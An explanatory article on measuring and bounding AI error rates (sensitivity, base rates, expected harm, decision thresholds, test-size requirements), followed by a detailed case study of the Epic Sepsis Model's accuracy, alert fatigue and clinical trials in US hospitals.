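# How inaccurate AI systems cause harm, and how to identify where accuracy must be guaranteed

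## How a wrong output becomes harm

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well it performs its task, such as how reliably a program finds disease on chest X-rays or a car's software detects pedestrians. Developers often report it as a single figure, the share of test cases the system got right (called overall accuracy here). Almost no system gets every case right. In many uses that matters little, since a dull song suggested by a music service wastes only a few minutes, but a patient can die if a program overlooks an infection.

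Anyone who operates such a system therefore needs to determine whether, and under which conditions, low accuracy would do serious damage. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers to the European Commission, put nearly the same question to developers in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), and named "critical, adversarial or damaging consequences" as what to look for.

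Some harm follows directly from the error, as when a doctor sends home a patient whom the software wrongly rated as healthy. Other harm occurs only if someone exploits the error. For example, if a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. Direct harm grows with how often the error occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for the error, so even a rare one may be worth exploiting if it is predictable.

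### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction

Many AI systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient has a disease. Each answer has one of four outcomes. The table gives their names, with numbers for an imaginary system that screens 10,000 people for a disease.

| | Disease present (100 people) | Disease absent (9,900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | True positive: 95 | False positive, or false alarm: 495 |
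| System does not flag the person | False negative, or miss: 5 | True negative: 9,405 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, which is also 95%. The base rate is the share of people examined who have the disease, here 1%. Positive predictive value, which engineers often call precision, is the share of flags that are right.

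Only 95 of the system's 590 flags, or 16%, are right, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. A doctor who receives a flag is therefore looking at a healthy person about five times out of six. This happens because the disease has a low base rate. Healthy people so outnumber sick ones that a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false flags, far more than the 95 true ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same software would raise 950 true flags and 450 false ones per 10,000 patients, so 68% of its flags would be right.

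Overall accuracy hides all this. The system above gets 95% of cases right, but a system that never flags anyone gets 99% right and finds no disease. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the opposite example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine email through.

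Overall accuracy also counts every error as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of criminal sentencing, where this means treating a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients differ in how they weigh those two outcomes, so no single weighting will suit everyone.

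### Adding up expected harm

The obvious repair is to weight each error by what it costs. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, does this for software that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, in readings from wearable sensors. If correct answers cost nothing, and leaving aside the fixed price of the screening itself, the average cost per person is:

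base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that in the imaginary screening programme a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The system's 5 misses and 495 false alarms then do 5 × 19 + 495 = 590 units of harm. The system that never flags anybody misses all 100 cases and does 1,900 units, more than three times as much, despite its 99% score. If the two errors are equally harmful, the system that never flags anybody is better, with 100 units of harm against 500. The two systems do equal harm when a miss is about 5.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. Judging which system is better therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the harm each kind of error does.

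Two simplifications remain in that formula. It assumes that every error does its damage, though a nurse or a second instrument may catch some of them, and it assumes one error rate for all circumstances. A fuller sum drops both assumptions:

expected harm per use = the sum, over all conditions of use, of (frequency of the condition × error rate in that condition × chance that no check catches the error × severity of the harm)

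Misses and false alarms need separate calculations because they differ in severity. The US standards agency NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The calculation uses this definition and splits the probability into three parts that an operator can measure, and sometimes change, individually.

Software that transcribes prescriptions, for example, can misread a handwritten dose. If 2% of prescriptions are handwritten, the software misreads the dose on 5% of those, and the pharmacist overlooks one misreading in ten, then a misread dose reaches a patient once in 10,000 prescriptions. Without the pharmacist's check, it happens once in 1,000. The calculation holds only if the pharmacist sees the original prescription. A pharmacist who reads only the software's transcript has little chance of noticing the error,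 so the share of misreadings overlooked rises towards 100%, even though the procedure still includes a check. A safeguard is an independent check only if it does not rely on the same information or model that produced the error.

### How an average hides a condition

The first two factors in the sum, frequency and error rate, explain how a system can have a low average error rate and still be dangerous in some conditions. For example, a system might err in 0.5% of cases in 99% of its uses, and in 50.5% of cases in the remaining 1%. Its average error rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50.5% = 1%, but about half of its errors come from that 1% of uses. If errors there also do ten times as much damage, because the rare condition is, say, driving in fog, that 1% of uses accounts for about 91% of the harm.

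Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 87%, and its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected, was 47%. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups, using the internal representations of this model and a second, non-medical one. In a group marked by male patients with a high body mass index, accuracy was slightly higher, at 89%, but sensitivity was only 10% (±10 percentage points). Fewer than a tenth of the images in that group showed an enlarged heart, so a model could reach high accuracy there by nearly always answering "no".

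An ordinary audit would probably have missed the group. When Bissoto and colleagues split the same images by recorded attributes such as sex, age and race, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%, compared with 10% to 98% across the clusters. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) called this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain subsets nobody has recognised. Their paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reported performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients.

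Breaking results down by group also does not show how reliable a system is for a particular person. Developers can usually train many models that have about the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different people, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. A job applicant rejected by one model might have passed under another with similar accuracy.

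### When a warning is worth acting on

Many systems produce a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts. Let p be the probability that the disease is present, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake only if the disease is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the disease is present, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

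p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on a flag is a 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, chance that it is right. The flags in the screening example were right 16% of the time, so following them up is sensible even though most are false. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule and stressed that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, odd as that looks. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

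The threshold for follow-up falls as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. In what Bench calls a toy model, the threshold is 38% when a patient with undetected atrial fibrillation has a 2.5% chance of a stroke within a year, 29% when the chance is 3.7%, and 22% when it is 5.5%. The chance of a stroke depends on the patient's other risk factors. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, reports results for a case where a miss counts as half as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

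Both costs are measured relative to the correct output. A detected disease still needs treatment, so C_FN is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct detection, as the derivation in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) makes explicit. The rule assigns the five-hundredth false alarm the same cost as the first, which is doubtful when the same few nurses have to answer all of them. It also needs reliable probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the cases the system rates at 10% should turn out positive.

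### What a guarantee of accuracy can mean

In ordinary software a tester who finds a fault can usually trace it to a line of code, and a programmer can repair it. A neural network offers no such line, as Wiesbrock (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*; its behaviour comes from a multitude of numerical settings that an algorithm fitted to examples, and some inputs will always defeat it. A promise that such a system never errs is therefore worthless. One failure in testing does not settle much either. It proves that failure is possible and leaves open how often it happens, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*

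A guarantee of accuracy should state a limit on the error rate, the conditions in which that limit applies, and the level of confidence that it holds. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies this to software that recognises stop signs. The tester sets a target failure rate, restricts the claim to the conditions the software was designed for, and uses the test results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. In the paper's example, the software has to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs.

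Even when a test finds no failures, confidence in a low error rate depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that chance must be 5% or less, which takes about 3/p independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 clean results, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. A model that passes all 520 prompts in a test may still fail on 0.57% of such prompts in the long run, or about one in 174. Ruling out an error rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

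Setting a separate error limit for each condition requires many more test cases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that abstain, declining or handing over to a person unless they seem likely to be right. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers are wrong, and the true error rate is 5%. To have an 80% chance of proving this, the operator needs 179 answered test cases. Proving it for fifty groups at once takes 450 in each group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each group needs 13,407.

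A guarantee for everyone has to hold in each group separately. Proving only the average takes less effort, but an acceptable average can hide a group for which the system fails too often. Wiesbrock gives the example of a hypothetical detector of people on railway tracks that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate and light-skinned people far less often than permitted. If the two groups are equally common, the average is still about the permitted rate.

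The conditions matter as much as the limit. Wiesbrock also imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will report 86%. With the mix Wiesbrock assumes for Germany, the figure is 90.7%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but only the last is the accuracy a German customer should expect. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. An accuracy figure has no clear meaning without a description of that domain, including how often each condition occurs.

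The guarantee no longer holds outside the stated conditions, and accuracy sometimes drops sharply. When Bench added random noise to the sensor signals to imitate poor equipment, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 on the same 15,377 test examples. Priye and colleagues tested a system that sorted users' requests and had a target of 90% correct answers. When they raised the share of requests outside its scope to 30%, correct answers fell to 75%. A statistical correction raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

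### What raises the accuracy a use needs

Evidence on this scale is expensive, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources from the worst risks. Operators therefore have to choose where to set a strict limit. Based on the expected-harm sum, five properties of a use should lower the limit.

The first consideration is how serious an error is. The ICO advises organisations to use this to decide which kind of error to avoid, and gives the example of software that filters job applications, where a false positive wastes an interview but a false negative denies a qualified person the chance of a job. An error is also worse if nobody can reverse its effects. Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which sets criteria for adding uses to the law's high-risk list, includes how easily people can reverse an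 outcome, and it doesn't allow harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to count as easily reversible.

Scale increases total harm even when the expected harm per use stays the same. An error rate of 0.1% means one mistake a day in an office that handles 1,000 cases a day, and 10,000 a day in a service that handles ten million. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it runs before anyone connects the incidents.

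The faster an error leads to harm, the less likely a check is to catch it in time. An editor with a day to read a draft may well find a false statement in it, but even an attentive driver probably won't notice within a second that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian. For uses that leave so little time, the operator should treat the chance that every check misses the error as close to 1.

Checks can also be weak when there is plenty of time. The UK government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* describes an employee who privately uses a chatbot to write a report and forgets to check it or has no time to. Such errors tend to go unnoticed until they become a crisis. According to NIST, people often assume that AI systems are more objective than humans and work well in all settings. An operator who relies on human review should therefore measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

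## Sepsis warnings in US hospitals

Hospitals depend on this kind of human review when they use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software raises an alert, and a nurse or doctor decides whether the patient is really ill. Researchers have studied both the errors of one such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, and how staff respond to it. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the software that holds the electronic records of 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

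In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, and its common signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Laboratories can test blood for bacteria, but Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) note in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* that this test takes too long and misses too many cases to guide urgent treatment.

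Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and delay raises the risk of death. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, put the rise in mortality at 4% for each hour of delay. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, cite about 8%. On either estimate, a warning that arrives a few hours before staff would have noticed the illness could save lives.

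The Epic model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes, using data from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold. When a patient's score passes it, the doctor or nurse who opens that patient's chart sees an alert.

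### Version 1 and the dispute over its accuracy

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs using fixed weights. Epic had fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. In an information sheet for customers, Epic reported the model's accuracy as an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, a system's sensitivity and the share of patients without sepsis it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect system has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so it does not depend on the base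 rate or on a hospital's choice of threshold. The share of alerts that are false depends on both, so a hospital cannot work it out from AUROC alone.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

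Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to such data can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. When researchers at the same university later looked only at scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

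Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up "hypothetical" and said they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would, as Epic said, produce fewer false alarms for ordinary ward staff, but it would also miss more than 67% of the cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

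Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a better argument, since a warning is only useful if staff have not already acted. But the model missed many more such patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The other 40%, about 680 patients, had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Adding Epic's 183 gives roughly 860 patients whom a good warning could have helped, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

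The model did no better in a very different setting. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. When they counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, the figures rose to about 42% and 31%. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

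### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had already tuned the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60% and measured everything else at that threshold.

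| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

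Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 and found no drop in AUROC when they used only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactic acid test as the cut-off. Epic seems to have fixed most of the problem that the score followed doctors' own suspicions.

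These thresholds show that copying another hospital's settings is risky. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold, but it would also have had more false alarms.

A hospital also cannot tell from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

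The last row of the table affects how to read the 60% sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and from 60% to 54% at Emory. Few of these patients could have had much warning from any system, but a hospital that is slow to run blood tests will have more of them.

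Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections that patients bring with them than on those they develop in hospital, which tend to be more complicated. It did worse at Michigan and OHSU, which contributed data only from large academic centres, where patients are sicker and stay longer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern in an earlier study of version 1 at nine hospitals, with lower accuracy where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Variation on this scale may not be inevitable, though a hospital can't know in advance whether the model it has bought will vary as much. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a model developed at Duke University at four new sites and found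 AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96.

The remedy is local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. For example, at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it on 198,494 new ones and recorded the scores without showing them to clinicians.

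Their results also depended on how they defined sepsis. AUROC was 0.89 under the definition Epic used for training, 0.94 under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. Under the training definition, a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of encounters, and 11.4% of those flags were correct. Accuracy also varied by department. For predictions eight hours ahead, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients have abnormal readings, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart. Validating the model in a hospital's emergency department therefore gives little information about its accuracy in intensive care.

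### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of the figures so far treat each hospital stay as a single prediction, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, or nearly 400 over a four-day stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting on the same patients. They ran version 2 silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%) of these hospitalisations.

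The model's AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient. It caught 62% of the sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about six patients without sepsis for every one with it. The AUROC was 0.62 when calculated per prediction, and about 4% of alerts were correct, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The gap arises because the methods use different scores. In the per-patient analysis, Tuttle and colleagues judged patients with sepsis by their highest score in the eight hours before it began, and patients without sepsis by their highest score of the whole stay. A woman's score might pass the threshold on each of her first three days in hospital, with no sepsis following, and again on the fourth day, six hours before she becomes septic. The per-patient analysis would count one success and leave out the three earlier alerts, although the doctors on her ward would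 have had three false alarms and one true one.

The difference in length of stay widens the gap. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis went home before the model had much chance to raise a false alarm about them. Clinicians cannot choose which scores to look at in this way, because they would have to know who will develop sepsis and when.

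The per-prediction analysis started two hours after admission. Every hour, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears, though the result depends on the eight-hour window. In the four-site study, it took between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next four hours, and between 21 and 35 to find one within twelve.

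An AUROC of 0.62 probably understates the model's performance at hospitals that have tuned it. Tufts used the general version, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that local training would have improved it. Wong and colleagues found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 at their four tuned sites, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84. The Tufts method may also lower the figure because it compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model gets no credit for assigning high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs. But false alarms were common even at the four tuned sites, where only 2% to 4% of alerts correctly predicted sepsis within four hours.

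Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think that early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so muting after an early alert also suppresses the later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because they found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. The two findings are compatible, but a hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with muting switched on, because that is the system its staff will use.

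The Tufts results also differed sharply by age.

| Age | Hospitalisations with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model had its highest AUROC in the youngest group, meaning it ranked those patients well, but also its lowest sensitivity. Few of them scored above 25, the threshold used for all ages, so the model missed about two thirds of their sepsis cases, though this estimate rests on only 54 cases. Among patients over 69, the same threshold flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. These older patients made up a quarter of hospitalisations but, by the figures in the table, accounted for about 60% of the false alarms.

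### When an alert is worth answering

Whether six false alerts for each true one is too many depends on what staff do in response. Doctors who evaluate prediction models often use a measure called net benefit, which puts true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. The threshold probability, pt, is the lowest chance of sepsis at which a clinician would want to act. It reflects the same trade-off as the cost threshold in the previous section. At a pt of 5%, each false alarm counts for 1/19 as much as a true alert. The threshold probability is separate from the alert threshold of 25, which is a score.

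At Tufts, the model raised about 650 true and 3,830 false alerts in 31,951 hospitalisations, counting one per patient. At a 5% threshold probability, net benefit is 650/31,951 − (3,830/31,951) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.014, equivalent to finding 14 cases of sepsis per 1,000 hospitalisations with no false alarms. At 20%, each false alarm counts for a quarter of a true alert and net benefit is −0.0096, so the hospital would do better to ignore the alerts. The break-even threshold is 14.5%, the same as the positive predictive value.

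A fair comparison also includes the option of using no model and checking every patient. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations, calculated from the Tufts figures.

| Threshold probability | Act on alerts | Check everyone | Check no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| 5% | 14 | −18 | 0 |
| 14.5% | 0 | −131 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | −209 | 0 |

If staff would do a check for even a 1% chance of sepsis, they should check everybody, since the model would only cause them to miss cases. Checking everybody and checking only the patients the model flags are equally good at a threshold of about 1.5%. The alerts are therefore useful for actions that become worth taking at a probability of sepsis between roughly 1.5% and 14.5%. Dutta and colleagues plotted a decision curve (a graph of net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities) for Mass General Brigham and also found that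 the model helped only at low thresholds.

On a ward, an alert can therefore justify a quick look at the patient, but not treatment. A 5% chance of sepsis might well be enough to justify a five-minute check by a nurse. Strong antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can harm someone who does not need them, so a doctor might want a probability of 20% or more before ordering them. The alert alone does not establish that probability, but the nurse's check could supply the missing evidence.

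Even the quick check is worthwhile only if staff do it once per patient. If they have to respond to every repeat alert, only 4% of the alerts will be right, which is too few to justify a check that is worth making at 5%. Net benefit is also calculated as if every true alert helps, but some patients will already be receiving treatment when the alert appears, and at Tufts the median warning time was only two hours.

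### How missed cases and false alarms cause harm

A case the model misses leads to harm if staff miss it too, or if they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. The 680 or so Michigan patients who had neither an alert nor prompt antibiotics are evidence that missed alerts and delayed treatment often coincide, but not that the model caused the delays. The same patients might have waited just as long without it. None of the accuracy studies described here was designed to count deaths. They may also understate the misses, because under the usual research definition, patients count as having sepsis only if they had a body fluid culture and received antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated are therefore counted as not having it.

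False alarms do harm more gradually. Clinicians who see many wrong alerts start to dismiss them without looking, a habit known as alert fatigue, and may then dismiss a true one. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that they were getting too many, according to EHRIntelligence. At Yale, the model raised more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. This figure comes from the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* by AgileMD, which sells a competing product. When an alert goes unacknowledged, the doctor may already be treating the patient, but a hospital can't rely on unacknowledged alerts to protect patients.

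Interviews help explain why staff stop responding. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and nurses who used version 1 at a Chicago hospital. All five who saw its alerts once a day or less were positive about it, compared with one of the five who saw them several times a day. Interviewees dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned patients whom the team was already evaluating for sepsis. They also complained that the system did not explain its alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians often cited sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful alerts, and rarely found them accurate or learned anything new from them.

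Simpler systems have the same problem. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital that used another company's alert. It applied fixed rules to signs such as temperature and heart rate. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% reported alert fatigue and 77.5% found it unhelpful. Most of those with complaints supported switching it off. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and annoyed users may have been more likely to reply.

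Alert fatigue links false alarms to missed cases. Lowering the model's threshold raises its sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. If staff respond by ignoring more alerts, the hospital may treat fewer cases in time. Neither net benefit nor the cost threshold accounts for this effect.

### Evidence that alerts can help

However, the largest randomised trial among these studies, SCREEN, found that sepsis alerts reduced deaths. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. At first, computers on every ward recorded alerts without showing them to anyone. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order, according to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that patients on wards with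 visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. After an alert, they were also 30% more likely to have a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is, and more than twice as likely to be given fluids.

The SCREEN alert used no machine learning. It appeared when a patient showed two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The response to the alert stood out. It went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it, and the hospitals had trained ward staff to respond, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists antibiotic overuse, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotic treatment, as possible unintended effects.

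A smaller randomised trial tested Epic's model in an emergency department in 2019, when only version 1 existed. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced them for another 313. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the following 28 days out of hospital. So even a model with poor accuracy can speed up treatment in some settings, but it does not do so reliably. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* describes a customised alert, built on Epic's software, for 7,084 emergency patients. The alert appeared before the first antibiotic order in 78% of cases but did not shorten the time to that order.

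Before-and-after studies report better results but are less reliable. In one that Dutta and colleagues discuss, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. They point out that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that a hospital campaigning against sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed 718,000 patients in English hospital groups and found that mortality fell in every group after it introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had already begun, however, the fall was significant in only two groups out of three.

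The best-known American success is TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Early warnings, few false alerts*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that clinicians adopted it at a rate of 89%, compared with about 10% for older tools. The head of the company that sells TREWS led that research. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, and patients whose sepsis was easy to recognise may have had both a faster response and a better chance of survival.

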